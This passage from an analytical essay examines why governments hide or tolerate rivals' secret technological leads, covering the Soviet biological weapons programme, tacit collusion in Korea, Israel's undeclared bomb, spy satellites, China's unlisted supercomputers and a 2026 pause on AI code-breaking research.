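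People in the programme called their cover stories legends. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian biology. Employees with some clearance heard that this was a cover for research on defence against enemy germs. Only those with higher clearance learned that the aim was to make weapons. The second story protected the secret if someone saw through the first, because it explained the guards and the dangerous germs. The Soviet Union also had a real biological defence programme, which made the second story easier to believe.

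The most secret research was code-named Ferment. Its scientists tried to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and to alter germs so that vaccines wouldn't protect against them. They also tried to give bacteria genes for substances that disturb the human nervous system. Much of this never got beyond the laboratory, and if the Soviet Union had fought a biological war in the 1980s, it would have relied mainly on older agents.

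### What the secrecy was for

The simplest motive was to hide a violation of the treaty. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote that the military had refused to give up its biological weapons but didn't mind signing the treaty. The treaty had no provision for inspections, so the generals thought nobody would find out.

Officials' later actions also fit this motive. In 1988, when foreign inspections were becoming more likely, the military soaked tons of usable anthrax in bleach to destroy it, then buried it on an island in the Aral Sea so that inspectors wouldn't find it. If the government had feared only an American arms build-up, it could have kept the anthrax and hidden it better.

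Some of the best documents come from Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, who kept copies of official papers and his own notes. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, credits the journalist David Hoffman with discovering the collection in an American archive. Hoffman used it in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. In the papers on biological weapons, mostly from 1989 and 1990, officials are concerned about exposure and discuss how to prepare the institutes for foreign visitors and what to tell other governments.

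These papers are a poor guide to what Soviet leaders were thinking when they founded Biopreparat, and Russia still keeps the founding decisions secret. In the early 1970s, those leaders may well have wanted to avoid provoking the United States into restarting its programme. They had reason to, because the Americans had tested their weapons at sea in the 1960s and could have rehired many of the people who had made them. But this is an inference from Soviet interests, and little in the available documents supports it.

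The idea that the Soviets hid Biopreparat to keep the United States from restarting its own programme also conflicts with what many people in Biopreparat said they believed. In his 1999 memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek recalls that when he joined, an officer told him about the treaty and added that the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Someone who believed the Americans had never stopped couldn't have been hiding the work to keep them from starting again. He might still have worried that they would work faster if they found out, though they would seem to need little encouragement if they were already running a secret programme.

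The belief wasn't absurd. Nixon's written order of 1969 confined the American programme to defence, but allowed research on the offensive uses of germs where defence required it, and from outside that research looks much like weapons work. In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison that it should have destroyed under Nixon's orders. That was far too little for a war, and the news came too late to explain the founding of Biopreparat, but it gave Soviet officials an example of American cheating. The belief was also convenient, since it reassured scientists who might have objected to breaking a treaty. It helps explain why people were willing to make the weapons, but is a weaker explanation for why they hid them.

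Secrecy also had a military use. A new strain of plague is most dangerous to an enemy that hasn't prepared a vaccine or drug against it. That is a reason to conceal the strain, by the test Green and Long apply to clandestine capabilities.

Some of the secrecy may not have been meant to avoid provoking the United States. Mahnken points out that the Soviet Union for some time did not disclose Perimetr, its version of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, even though the system could deter only an enemy that knew about it. A government that hid Perimetr could well have hidden a germ programme out of habit. Of the possible motives, the wish to conceal a treaty violation has the best support in the documents, at least for the late 1980s.

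### When the Americans exaggerated

While the Soviet Union was hiding its weapons, American intelligence was trying to make it believe in weapons the United States didn't have. From 1959, the FBI and the army ran an operation in which Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, pretended to spy for Soviet military intelligence (David Wise, *Cassidy's Run*, 2000). In the 1960s, Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, the centre of American research on chemical weapons. He gave the Soviets thousands of pages, most of them genuine, along with false reports that American chemists had succeeded with a nerve gas called GJ, which they had actually failed to make stable. The Americans hoped that Soviet chemists would waste years on it.

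Such a trick can backfire if the rival solves the problem. The Soviet Union later developed the extremely poisonous Novichok nerve agents, and Wise raises the possibility that the false reports spurred that work. No Soviet document confirms this. Soviet chemists were already working on nerve agents and would probably have looked for stronger ones anyway, so the operation may have changed little.

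Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, made a more troubling claim about biological weapons in a 2000 article, *Polyakov's Run*. He wrote that American intelligence had also used double agents to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing the biological programme it had given up in 1969. If so, the United States helped convince the Soviet Union that the programme still existed.

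The timing fits, because Soviet leaders approved the expansion in the years after Nixon's announcement. But it isn't clear that the false reports reached the people who made the decision, or that those people believed them. They also had other reasons to go ahead. The military already had a programme it didn't want to lose, and Ovchinnikov's argument depended on advances in genetics that anyone could read about in Western journals. The deception may have strengthened a suspicion Soviet officials already held and made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue for stopping, but there is no good evidence that it caused the expansion.

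A later American deception is better documented. In 1983 and 1984, the US Army tested an interceptor meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles four times. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the Defense Department had a plan to make near misses look like hits. Mahnken writes that the testers would have blown up the target if the interceptor got close enough, but the early interceptors missed by too much. GAO found that the department dropped the plan before the third test and that the fourth interceptor did hit its target, though the testers had made the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensor to find. GAO describes the aim as influencing Soviet perceptions and arms control talks. According to Mahnken, the deception was later aimed at making the Soviet Union spend money on its own defences.

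The deception probably had little effect by itself, but Soviet papers show how the country responded to American missile defence as a whole. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan for defences against nuclear missiles, in March 1983. A Soviet commission of scientists, officers and industry representatives concluded that even prototypes of its laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless used the American plan to win approval in July 1985 for two huge packages of research on missile defence and space weapons. Podvig found that few of the projects were new, and one, a space laser, dated from 1976. He thinks the packages are unlikely to have measurably increased the strain on the Soviet economy. After 1986, Soviet planners increasingly turned to cheaper ways of getting missiles past a defence or attacking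 its satellites.

The Soviet Union sometimes responded to American projects much more directly. In November 1984, two weeks after the second test of an American anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon. In an earlier and more expensive example from Mahnken, the Soviet Union began its MiG-25 fighter and SA-5 anti-aircraft missile in response to American high-altitude, high-speed aircraft, most of which never entered service. But Soviet officials mostly used "Star Wars" as a new argument for things they already wanted, and the supporters of Biopreparat could have used American lies about germ weapons the same way.

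### How the secret came out

The first big breach of secrecy was an accident. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which can cause natural outbreaks, and kept to this story for more than a decade. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been that day. In a 1994 paper, they showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line.

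American officials suspected the truth much earlier. They had already noticed possible germ weapons sites in satellite pictures, and reports of the deaths reached the West within months. In March 1980, the US government asked Moscow for an explanation and got the story about meat. Several American scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible at the time. From 1984, the Reagan administration said publicly that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty.

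The Soviet cover story lasted partly because an earlier, doubtful accusation by the United States had made people wary of American claims. In 1981, the United States had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading fungal poisons, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others found that the samples were mostly bee droppings.

Biopreparat remained largely unknown until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence about the organisation's size and its work on antibiotic-resistant plague. This was far more useful than the evidence from Sverdlovsk, which pointed to one military laboratory and was consistent with a small programme or leftover stocks.

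Britain and the United States now kept the secret too. On 14 May 1990, their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a private protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memorandum about the programme. The subject was so sensitive that the typist left gaps for someone to write in "biological weapons" by hand. Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev that summer. They were also negotiating with him about German unification and cuts in nuclear weapons, and a public scandal could have wrecked those talks or weakened him against his opponents at home.

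In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts denied everything, though not always consistently. At Koltsovo, a staff member mentioned working with smallpox, which the institute had no right to keep, and his superiors then denied it. When Soviet experts visited American sites that December, they saw disused plants and ordinary medical laboratories. Alibek, who was among them, later wrote that the trip convinced him the Americans had ended their weapons program. More than twenty years had passed since it ended, and his career had rested on the assumption that it continued.

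Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the violation to Bush early in 1992. In April he ordered an end to the offensive work, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Alibek, who had been a senior official in the programme, moved to the United States later that year and described it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas note that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that the whole programme had closed. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to either country, and later Russian officials again denied having had an offensive programme.

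### Why the Americans did not start again

By 1992, the US government knew that its main rival had spent two decades building biological weapons, which the United States had given up. The government protested, sent inspectors and later helped pay to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant, but it did not restart its own biological weapons program.

Nixon's reasons for ending the American biological weapons programme still applied. His advisers had found that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States didn't need them because it had nuclear weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. The United States also had an interest in a worldwide ban, since germs could give a poor country a cheap way to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. Restarting the programme would have meant leaving or breaking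 the treaty and showing other countries that the weapons were worth having. By the time American officials had good evidence of the Soviet programme, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and they had more to gain from pressing Moscow to stop.

The last reason makes it risky to judge from 1990 how the United States would have reacted in 1975 or 1980. Chemical weapons are a better comparison. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building up its chemical arsenal, and in 1987 the United States began making chemical weapons again after an 18-year break. It also publicly accused the Soviet Union of having germ weapons in those years, but responded only with more research on defence. No treaty yet banned the possession of chemical weapons, and the US army still had a stockpile and a plan for using them. American leaders in the 1980s were willing to match a Soviet build-up, but apparently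 not with a weapon they had renounced and had little use for.

Soviet leaders probably didn't need to hide Biopreparat to prevent an American offensive programme, but secrecy did delay other responses. American spending on biological defence rose several-fold in the 1980s, when officials had only suspicions to go on. With Pasechnik's information ten years earlier, they could have prepared vaccines and drugs against particular Soviet strains, and the Soviet Union would have had to explain itself to the other countries that had signed the treaty.

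## Can rivals benefit from keeping the same secret?

When Britain and the United States learned about Biopreparat, they protested in private, partly because a scandal might have weakened Gorbachev. A government that discovers a rival's secret can have its own reasons to keep it. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), the political scientist Austin Carson calls this tacit collusion when rivals do it without an agreement. His best-known example is the air war over Korea.

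### Soviet pilots in Korea

Soviet pilots fought in every major air battle of the Korean War from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. They wore Chinese uniforms and flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Their commanders kept them away from the front line and the sea, where the enemy might capture a pilot who bailed out. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a discussion of Carson's book on covert war, John Schuessler gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, including anti-aircraft crews. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft.

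American intelligence soon learned of the Soviet involvement. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that describe a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union and put the number of Russians involved at up to 30,000. The American government could have embarrassed Moscow by publishing this, but it kept quiet.

Carson argues that both governments kept the secret because they feared a much bigger war. If Americans had learned who was flying the planes, many would have demanded retaliation. Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official at the time, reportedly told the historian Jon Halliday years later that the public would have expected the government to do something, and that a wider war with the Soviets was what the government most wanted to avoid.

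Each government also learned something about the other from the silence. By disguising its pilots, Moscow showed that it would help its allies but didn't want an open fight with the United States. Washington showed similar restraint by not exposing them. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*), Carson argues that exposing a rival invites pressure at home and suggests that the government doing it doesn't care about keeping the war limited. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman and compares limited war to a play in which the rivals can see each other backstage, but the public sees only what happens on the stage.

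Carson tested his theory on foreign interventions in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. By Schuessler's account, it correctly explains both the outcome and the reasons for it in 12 of 16 cases. But Schuessler sees a tension in the theory. If a big war would be a disaster for everybody, it is odd that hawks have so much influence and that rivals find it so hard to reassure each other. He suspects that these secrets lasted because the great powers could tolerate losing the wars, and he doubts that the United States and China would behave the same way in a war over Taiwan.

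Jessica Weeks, another contributor to the discussion, points out that a democratic leader who responds only in secret may look weak, and may look worse if the secret gets out. She also notes that Carson partly explains one country's silence by the silence of others, which leaves the others' silence unexplained.

### When a laggard would keep the leader's secret

Carson writes about wars, but the difference between private and public knowledge could matter in a technology race too. Suppose a government learns that a rival has a new weapon. Matching it would cost 60 and add security worth only 40, so the government would rather do nothing. If the public finds out, however, doing nothing would lose the government support worth 30. It would then build the weapon, because a net loss of 20 is better than a loss of 30. This government should keep its rival's secret unless exposing the rival would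 bring it more than 20, for instance in sympathy from allies.

If matching the weapon were worth 70, the government would build it whether or not the public knew, and might welcome publicity to help raise the money. Tacit collusion therefore requires a laggard that would prefer not to respond. A laggard's silence is poor evidence that it has accepted the leader's lead, because it may have other reasons to stay quiet. When Truman hinted at the American bomb in July 1945, Stalin hid how much he knew about it, probably to protect his spies, and within a month he ordered an all-out effort to build one.

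### Israel's undeclared bomb

Israel built a nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The historian Avner Cohen concludes in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) that Israel assembled its first crude nuclear devices just before the war of June 1967. In public, Israel promised only that it would not be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced.

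The following summer, President Nixon's advisers debated what to do about this. Some wanted to withhold the Phantom fighter aircraft Israel had ordered until it gave firmer assurances. In a declassified memorandum of 19 July 1969, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He thought the Soviets might prefer not to know, and feared that public knowledge might lead them to offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. That would tie the Arab states more closely to Moscow and make American involvement in a war more likely.

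Kissinger doubted that the United States could make Israel give up the bomb. Persuading Israel to keep quiet about it seemed more achievable, so he suggested that the United States might settle for keeping Israel's possession of the bomb from becoming "an established international fact".

Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. No American record of what they agreed has surfaced, so historians have reconstructed it from later documents. Israel apparently undertook not to test or declare a nuclear weapon, and the United States stopped pressing it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. American visits to Dimona also ended. In February 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the treaty.

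Friends reached this understanding by talking, so it wasn't tacit collusion. But it made tacit collusion by Israel's enemies possible. Arab governments and Moscow suspected the truth and could avoid responding publicly as long as nobody confirmed it.

The American reasoning closely matches a model in Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. The model has a country that may break a rule, a second country that may copy it, and an enforcer that knows more than the second country does. The enforcer hides a violation if it can't reverse it and learning of it would lead the second country to break the rule too. Otherwise, it exposes the violation. The second country might break the rule because it feels threatened, or because it concludes that the rule no longer means much.

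The model depends on the difference between a possible threat and a certain one. Suppose that building a bomb would lower a country's payoff by 30, and that being without one beside a nuclear-armed neighbour would lower it by 50. The country will build a bomb only if it thinks its neighbour is more than 60 percent likely to have one. At first, there is a 40 percent chance that the neighbour has a bomb it won't give up, a 20 percent chance that it has a programme the enforcer can stop, and a 40 percent chance that it has neither.

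If the enforcer exposes only the programmes it can stop, a country that hears nothing puts the chance that its neighbour has a bomb at 50 percent and doesn't arm. If the enforcer exposed every bomb, the country would arm whenever its neighbour had one. But the policy works only while suspicion stays moderate. If the neighbour initially had a 60 percent chance of having a bomb and a 20 percent chance of having no programme, a country that heard nothing would put the chance of a bomb at 75 percent and arm anyway. Carnegie and Carson make a similar point about the non-proliferation rules, which lose credibility if countries suspect that the enforcer is hiding violations.

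### Did ambiguity restrain Egypt?

Egypt was the country most likely to react. In the 1960s, President Nasser threatened a preventive war if Israel acquired nuclear weapons. An announcement from Israel would have forced him to either carry out the threat or back down in public. Israel made no announcement, and Egypt never built a bomb. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1981.

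It is hard to know how much Israel's silence had to do with this. Egypt had lost Sinai and much of its army in 1967 and could hardly afford a nuclear programme, and the Soviet Union would not give it a bomb. From 1979, Egypt also had a peace treaty with Israel and substantial American aid to protect. In 1986, a former Dimona technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs from inside the plant. Israel still confirmed nothing, and Egypt did not start a weapons programme. Either the lack of official confirmation mattered more than the photographs, or Egypt would not have started a programme even if Israel had confirmed its own.

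Israel's ambiguity did not restrain everyone. Libya tried to get a bomb from 1970 onwards, and Iraq's nuclear ambitions worried Israel enough that it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Both governments had other motives, including prestige and, for Iraq, rivalry with Iran. The declassified papers are good evidence of what American officials feared, but much weaker evidence that an Israeli announcement would have set off an Arab nuclear programme that silence prevented.

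### Spy satellites that nobody mentioned

In August 1960, the American satellite programme CORONA returned its first film from orbit. That one-day mission produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than U-2 spy planes had in four years, according to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007). The government told the public that the launches were part of a scientific programme called Discoverer.

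The U-2 spy plane flights had just shown how much public acknowledgement could matter. Soviet radar had tracked the planes since 1956, but Moscow had said little in public about flights it couldn't stop. In May 1960, it shot one down, President Eisenhower publicly took responsibility, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, broke up a summit meeting in Paris. In an estimate that August, American intelligence analysts concluded that acknowledging spy satellites would compel the Soviet Union to react. This is unusually direct evidence of secrecy meant to avoid alarming a rival, although the officials feared attacks on the satellites more than a bigger Soviet satellite programme.

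Some insiders disagreed. Richard Leghorn, whose company made CORONA's camera, argued in 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, which was the "worst possible" way to present them. Others wanted to understate the program's progress, not just stay silent about it. At a meeting in October 1960, officials discussed reporting false difficulties and failures to mislead the Soviets and the American public. Richelson's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* explains that President Kennedy chose strict secrecy because he worried that Moscow would be more tempted to interfere if the United States admitted what it was doing. In 1962, the Defense Department restricted information about all military space launches, because hiding only the spy satellites would have drawn attention to them.

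The Soviets already suspected a great deal. Their press and radio had claimed that even American weather satellites were used for spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*. In 1962, Moscow proposed that the United Nations ban spying from space. It dropped the proposal the next year, by which time it had its own photographic satellites. In 1964, Khrushchev told an American visitor that Soviet satellites had photographed American bases, and suggested that the United States could watch Cuba the same way instead of sending planes.

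According to American Heritage, the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept each other's spy satellites without a formal agreement, because leaders on both sides thought they gained more from watching than they lost from being watched. Both countries developed weapons that could destroy satellites, but neither attacked the other's. In their 1972 arms control treaties, they promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of checking compliance. The Space Review calls this phrase a euphemism for intelligence systems, mainly satellites, that neither country publicly discussed. The United States did not officially admit that it had photographic spy satellites until 1978.

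American silence made it easier for Moscow to tolerate American spy satellites, since it didn't have to answer a public boast about spying on its territory. But the silence probably mattered less than two other facts. In 1960 the Soviet Union had no good way to shoot the satellites down, and a few years later it wanted to protect its own.

### What a shared secret needs

In Korea and in space, only a few governments could see what was happening, and their intelligence services were good enough to learn what the other side was hiding. This mattered because a rival that only suspects a secret programme may imagine something worse and attack it, as in the model by Debs and Monteiro. The governments could also keep most of the evidence from newspapers and legislatures. Winter-Levy thinks this has become harder now that anyone can buy satellite pictures and amateur investigators can identify foreign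 agents.

The arrangement can survive exposure. Carson describes "open secrets" such as American aid to Afghan rebels in the 1980s, which the press covered widely but the government declined to acknowledge. By refusing to confirm what it is doing, a government can still signal restraint and avoid officially challenging its rival, though the refusal protects leaders less once voters know.

The rivals must also fear escalation more than they want to win. If one of them thinks losing would be unacceptable, it has little reason to help hide the other's lead. Even when a shared secret keeps a conflict small, it may encourage more of the behaviour it hides. Carson warns that a government may be more willing to intervene if it is confident its rival won't expose it. A leader in a technology race might likewise push ahead faster if it expected its rivals to say nothing.

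### The code-breaking secret of 2026

Several AI companies and the US government shared a secret for months in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

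VandeHei could not say whether every company had complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cites a Reuters report that all three had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for such sensitive research and demanding to see important findings first.

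In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

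The statement does not mention a pause, and it cites an argument against slowing such research that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had made the day before. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to fix them, but it opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies.

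Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. A pause in American laboratories gains time only if others are well behind or would have relied on stealing the work. If a Chinese laboratory is close to the same discovery, the pause mainly delays the defenders. The officials who asked for the pause seem to have worried more about theft than about independent discovery.

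None of this is tacit collusion about a lead, because the companies coordinated explicitly with the government and their stated aim was to stop attackers from using the findings. They also announced that AI can find such weaknesses. A company trying not to alarm its rivals would have hidden this, since it shows every code-breaking agency in the world that the work is feasible. Withholding the dates might also hide how early the companies' models could do this work, but the dates could help attackers too, by indicating how powerful a model they would need.

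There is no public evidence of tacit collusion between AI rivals. In such a case, a company might learn that a competitor has a far stronger unreleased model and keep quiet because its own investors would otherwise demand a costly effort to catch up. Conditions for this are poor because many laboratories in at least two countries are competing, their employees talk and change jobs, and a company that already wants to spend more can use a competitor's success to raise the money. Companies that wanted to slow down together could also say so openly, without keeping anyone's lead secret.

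The American and Chinese governments are better able to keep such a secret because they have intelligence services and can classify what they learn. But either government could respond to the other's lead in secret, so keeping the public ignorant would restrain a government only if its leaders didn't want to race. If the two governments did have such an arrangement, outsiders might not know for a long time. Most Americans didn't learn for decades that their pilots had fought Soviet pilots over Korea.

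## Has China understated its technology to avoid an American response?

China seems to have hidden a technological lead from the United States at least once. In 2021, it reportedly had the world's two fastest supercomputers but entered neither in the public ranking. The evidence mostly suggests that China did this because it feared losing access to American technology, rather than as part of an old strategy of concealment. There is much less evidence that it feared American researchers would work faster in response.

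### Deng Xiaoping's advice

After 1989, Deng Xiaoping, who was still China's most powerful politician, advised the country to follow *tao guang yang hui*, an idiom about hiding one's light that is usually translated as "hide your capabilities and bide your time". In *The long game*, Rush Doshi (2021) argues that China has used three successive strategies to try to displace the United States as the leading power in Asia and the world. Deng's phrase guided the first, in which China quietly blunted American power. According to The National Interest's *New Book Hints at Biden's Strategic Approach to China*, Doshi dates this strategy from 1989 to 2008. He thinks the Tiananmen Square crisis, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union had shown China's leaders how vulnerable they were.

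According to Brookings, Doshi compared Communist Party texts with what China did. Chinese officials read Deng Xiaoping's phrase "hide your capabilities and bide your time" differently from Doshi. Dai Bingguo, a senior official in charge of foreign policy, wrote in 2010 that it meant being modest and not seeking to lead or dominate others. He complained that foreigners thought China's talk of peaceful development was a smokescreen. Some scholars also doubt that China has had any single grand strategy.

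If Doshi is right, China should have become less modest once it felt stronger, and it did become more assertive after 2008. But a country with no long-term plan might also demand more as it gets richer, so this doesn't settle the dispute. Even on Doshi's reading, Deng was advising a weak country on how to avoid a strong one's attention, which is different from hiding a lead. By Doshi's dating, China had also changed strategy about a decade before its fastest computers stopped appearing in the ranking.

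### Made in China 2025

In May 2015, the Chinese government published an ambitious industrial plan, Made in China 2025. It named ten sectors, including computer chips, robots and aircraft, in which China should catch up with or overtake foreign companies. It aimed for China to make 40 percent of its own core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

The plan gave American officials a convenient list of China's ambitions. In March 2018, the Trump administration published an investigation that tied the plan to Chinese trade practices it called "unreasonable," according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Made in China 2025*. By June, President Trump was threatening tariffs on up to $450 billion of Chinese imports.

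China's government then began to play the plan down. In Reuters' *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* (2018), three state media journalists said they had orders not to use its name, though two others had received no such instructions. A diplomat told Reuters that some Chinese officials now thought promoting the plan so loudly had been a mistake. Eliot Chen's *"Made in China 2025" Unmade?* analysed official media and concluded that the sudden disappearance of coverage was probably a direct response to the trade dispute.

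The policy continued. In its 2016 guidance, the central government told local governments to support the plan with money. It left the plan out of its guidance in late 2018, but the new guidance showed that China had dropped the plan "in name only", according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on 'Made in China'*. State investors set up a second national chip fund in 2019 and a third in 2024, each larger than the one before.

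Dropping the name "Made in China 2025" could hardly deceive American trade officials, who had already read the plan. The first tariffs took effect in July 2018 anyway. Dropping it may still have been useful in negotiations, because Trump could cite this as proof that he had made China give up the plan. China was also mostly behind in the plan's ten sectors, so it was hiding an ambition to catch up rather than a lead.

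### The supercomputers missing from the ranking

China did lead in supercomputing. Since 1993, the Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest scientific computers twice a year by how quickly they solve a standard set of equations, a test called the Linpack benchmark. Operators run the test themselves and choose whether to submit the result. Chinese machines came first on 11 of the 20 lists from 2010 to 2019, according to *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), an editorial in Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party.

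China's silence about its fastest supercomputers began in June 2019. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that China had a machine capable of more than 200 petaflops, or 200 million billion calculations per second. The American machine that topped that month's list of the fastest supercomputers had managed 148.6. According to the newspaper's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'*, Chinese officials withheld the machine to avoid worsening trade tensions. Within days of the list's release, the United States put five Chinese supercomputer developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that effectively bars them from buying American technology.

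By 2021, engineers in several countries were competing to reach exascale, or 1,000 petaflops. An anonymous source told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that two Chinese machines, OceanLight in Wuxi and Tianhe-3, had passed that mark on the Linpack test in March of that year. OceanLight had a sustained speed of 1.05 exaflops. Neither machine appeared on the Top500 list. The first exascale machine on the list was the American Frontier, in May 2022, so China may have held the lead for 14 months without claiming it.

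The exact speeds are uncertain. Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who co-founded the Top500, said in 2023 that the Chinese had not run the benchmark on these machines, according to Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. But he had no doubt the machines existed, because Chinese scientists had published research done on them. For one paper, a team used about 42 million processor cores on OceanLight to simulate a quantum computer, and entered the work for the Gordon Bell Prize, one of the field's highest honours.

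China was therefore hiding its lead from newspapers and politicians much more than from American experts. This resembles the open secrets that Carson describes in war. It also suggests that faster American research was not China's main fear. A government with that fear would have tried hardest to keep the news from the American laboratories that build rival machines, whose staff read the prize papers.

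### What Chinese scientists feared

People close to the decision have mostly blamed the United States. A Chinese scientist involved in the work said in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not permitted to submit results. He speculated that the United States might further restrict the flow of technology to China if China had the world's fastest computer. Global Times gave the same reason in 2024, writing that companies that do well on the list risk being blacklisted. It had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but its explanation matches what the scientists said privately.

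China may have had other reasons for staying off the list. Some experts who spoke to The Next Platform in 2021 suspected that it didn't want to take first place only to lose it to Frontier a few months later. Another thought China might be trying to make the list worthless by leaving American machines without competition. Fear of losing first place could explain one missed list, but hardly why the machines were still missing years later. Nor does it explain their absence from China's own ranking, where Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* found no exascale machine. The 100 computers on that ranking had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflops, while Dongarra thought China had at least three unlisted machines with between 1.3 and 1.7 exaflops each.

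The silence did little to prevent sanctions. In April 2021, a month after the reported test runs, the United States blacklisted seven more Chinese organisations, including the centre in Wuxi and the company that designed Tianhe-3's processors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) cited their involvement in building supercomputers for the Chinese military. Military use could lead to sanctions whatever a machine's rank, so keeping a machine out of the rankings protected it only partly. American measures might have been harsher if China had claimed first place, but there is no way to check.

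### Why China showed its next machine

In June 2026, China returned to the top of the list of the world's fastest supercomputers with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops and overtook the American El Capitan, at 1.809. Addison Snell, who runs a firm that analyses the industry, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition but not by the machine's speed (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

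LineShine's builders had less to lose from sanctions than earlier teams because the United States had already blacklisted the Shenzhen centre in 2021 and the machine uses processors designed in China. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* points out that Washington can't hold back a machine by withholding Western parts it doesn't use.

Suppose first place is worth 30 units to a computing centre, and claiming it raises the chance of new sanctions by 40 percentage points. If the centre depends on imported parts, it would lose 100 units under sanctions. Its expected loss from claiming first place is then 40, more than the 30 it would gain, so it should stay silent. If it can buy nearly everything at home, it might lose only 20 under sanctions. The expected loss falls to 8, so it should claim first place. A centre that stayed silent for fear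 of speeding up American research would have no such reason to change its mind, because the news would alarm American laboratories just as much whoever made the parts.

The builders' choice of what to reveal also suggests that they were protecting suppliers. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the machine's speed, memory, network and software in detail, but the builders did not disclose who manufactured the processors or by what process. The manufacturer's name matters more than the speed to an official looking for the next company to blacklist. If the builders had been worried about an American research effort, they would have had more reason to hide the speed.

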